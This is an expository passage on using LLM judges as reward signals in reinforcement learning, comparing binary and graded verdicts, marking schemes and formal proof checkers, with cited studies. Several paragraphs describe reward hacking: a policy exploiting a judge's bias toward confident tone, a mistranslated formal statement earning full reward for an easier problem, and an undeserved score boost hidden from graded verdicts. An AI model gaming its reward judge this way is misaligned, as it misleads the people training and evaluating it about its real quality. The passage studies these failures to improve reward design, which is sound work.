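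The method for writing the marking schemes comes from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025). Without a reference solution or marking scheme, all six judges tested in the paper gave scores that were too high, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. With both, the average error of the best judge, o3, fell from 1.68 points to 0.96.

Ma and colleagues also used judges to choose the best of 16 proofs. Human experts gave an average of 4.14 points to the proofs chosen by a 0-to-7 grader and 2.48 to those chosen by a simple right-or-wrong judge. Always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62. A strict right-or-wrong judge has no basis for choosing when none of the 16 proofs is fully correct. But the 0-to-7 grader also had a marking scheme and combined several gradings, so its finer scale may explain only part of the gap.

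Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle remove the need for a judge. The model writes its proof in a formal language and a program checks every step, which restores the binary success reward. Shao and colleagues mention two such systems, AlphaProof, which reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 IMO, and Seed-Prover, which solved five of the six problems in 2025.

The formal statement must still match the meaning of the original problem. If a mistranslation makes the problem easier, proving the easier version earns the full reward. Hard theorems also lead again to groups in which every attempt fails.

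### Does a yes or no remove the judge's errors?

Rounding a judge's estimate of quality to yes or no removes errors far from the cutoff and enlarges those near it. Suppose the estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the judge reports only whether the estimate is above 0.5. An answer with a true quality of 0.9 will almost always pass, but one with a true quality of 0.55 will fail about 31% of the time, losing the whole reward because of a small error.

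Rounding the judge's estimate to pass or fail doesn't remove a consistent bias either. If a confident tone adds 0.2 to the estimate, confident answers that would otherwise have scored between 0.3 and 0.5 now pass. The binary verdict does limit how far a policy can exploit the bias, because an answer that already passes earns no extra reward for sounding more confident. With a graded score, the policy could keep earning slightly more.

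But the verdicts also hide changes in the scores, which *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) explains mathematically. If every score doubles its distance from the cutoff, no verdict changes. Adding a third grade creates a second cutoff, which makes such a stretch detectable if the scores follow a normal distribution. In tests based on a real judge's scores for mathematics and science answers, all 14 artificial stretches were undetectable from the yes-or-no verdicts but detectable with three grades.

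Adding more grades can't reveal every flaw. Cole constructed two policies with identical grades on every criterion, although their predicted accuracy differed by 18 points. In this example, an undeserved boost raised all the scores in the same proportions as real improvement would. Searches found no equally hidden flaw in ordinary training, but ruling one out requires a check that doesn't rely on the judge.

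Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared the two kinds of verdict directly. They trained models on rubrics, using a judge that marked each criterion either as true/false or on a scale from 0 to 10. The 0-to-10 marks led to better scores in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge but only three of the eight with the weaker one. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

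The stronger judge's scores from 0 to 10 were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts. The scores probably helped because they produced fewer ties, which gave GRPO more differences to learn from. But Shu and colleagues had found that with images, yes-or-no scores trained better models than continuous ones, so the best scale seems to depend on the judge and the task.

A few clearly defined grades may be a good compromise. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), twelve graduate students and six language models rated the same items on several scales, and people and models agreed most when using a scale from 0 to 5. A designer who prefers a binary reward can still have the judge give these grades and convert them to pass or fail only for training. The designer could use the stored grades to check whether answers are improving or just clustering slightly above the cutoff.
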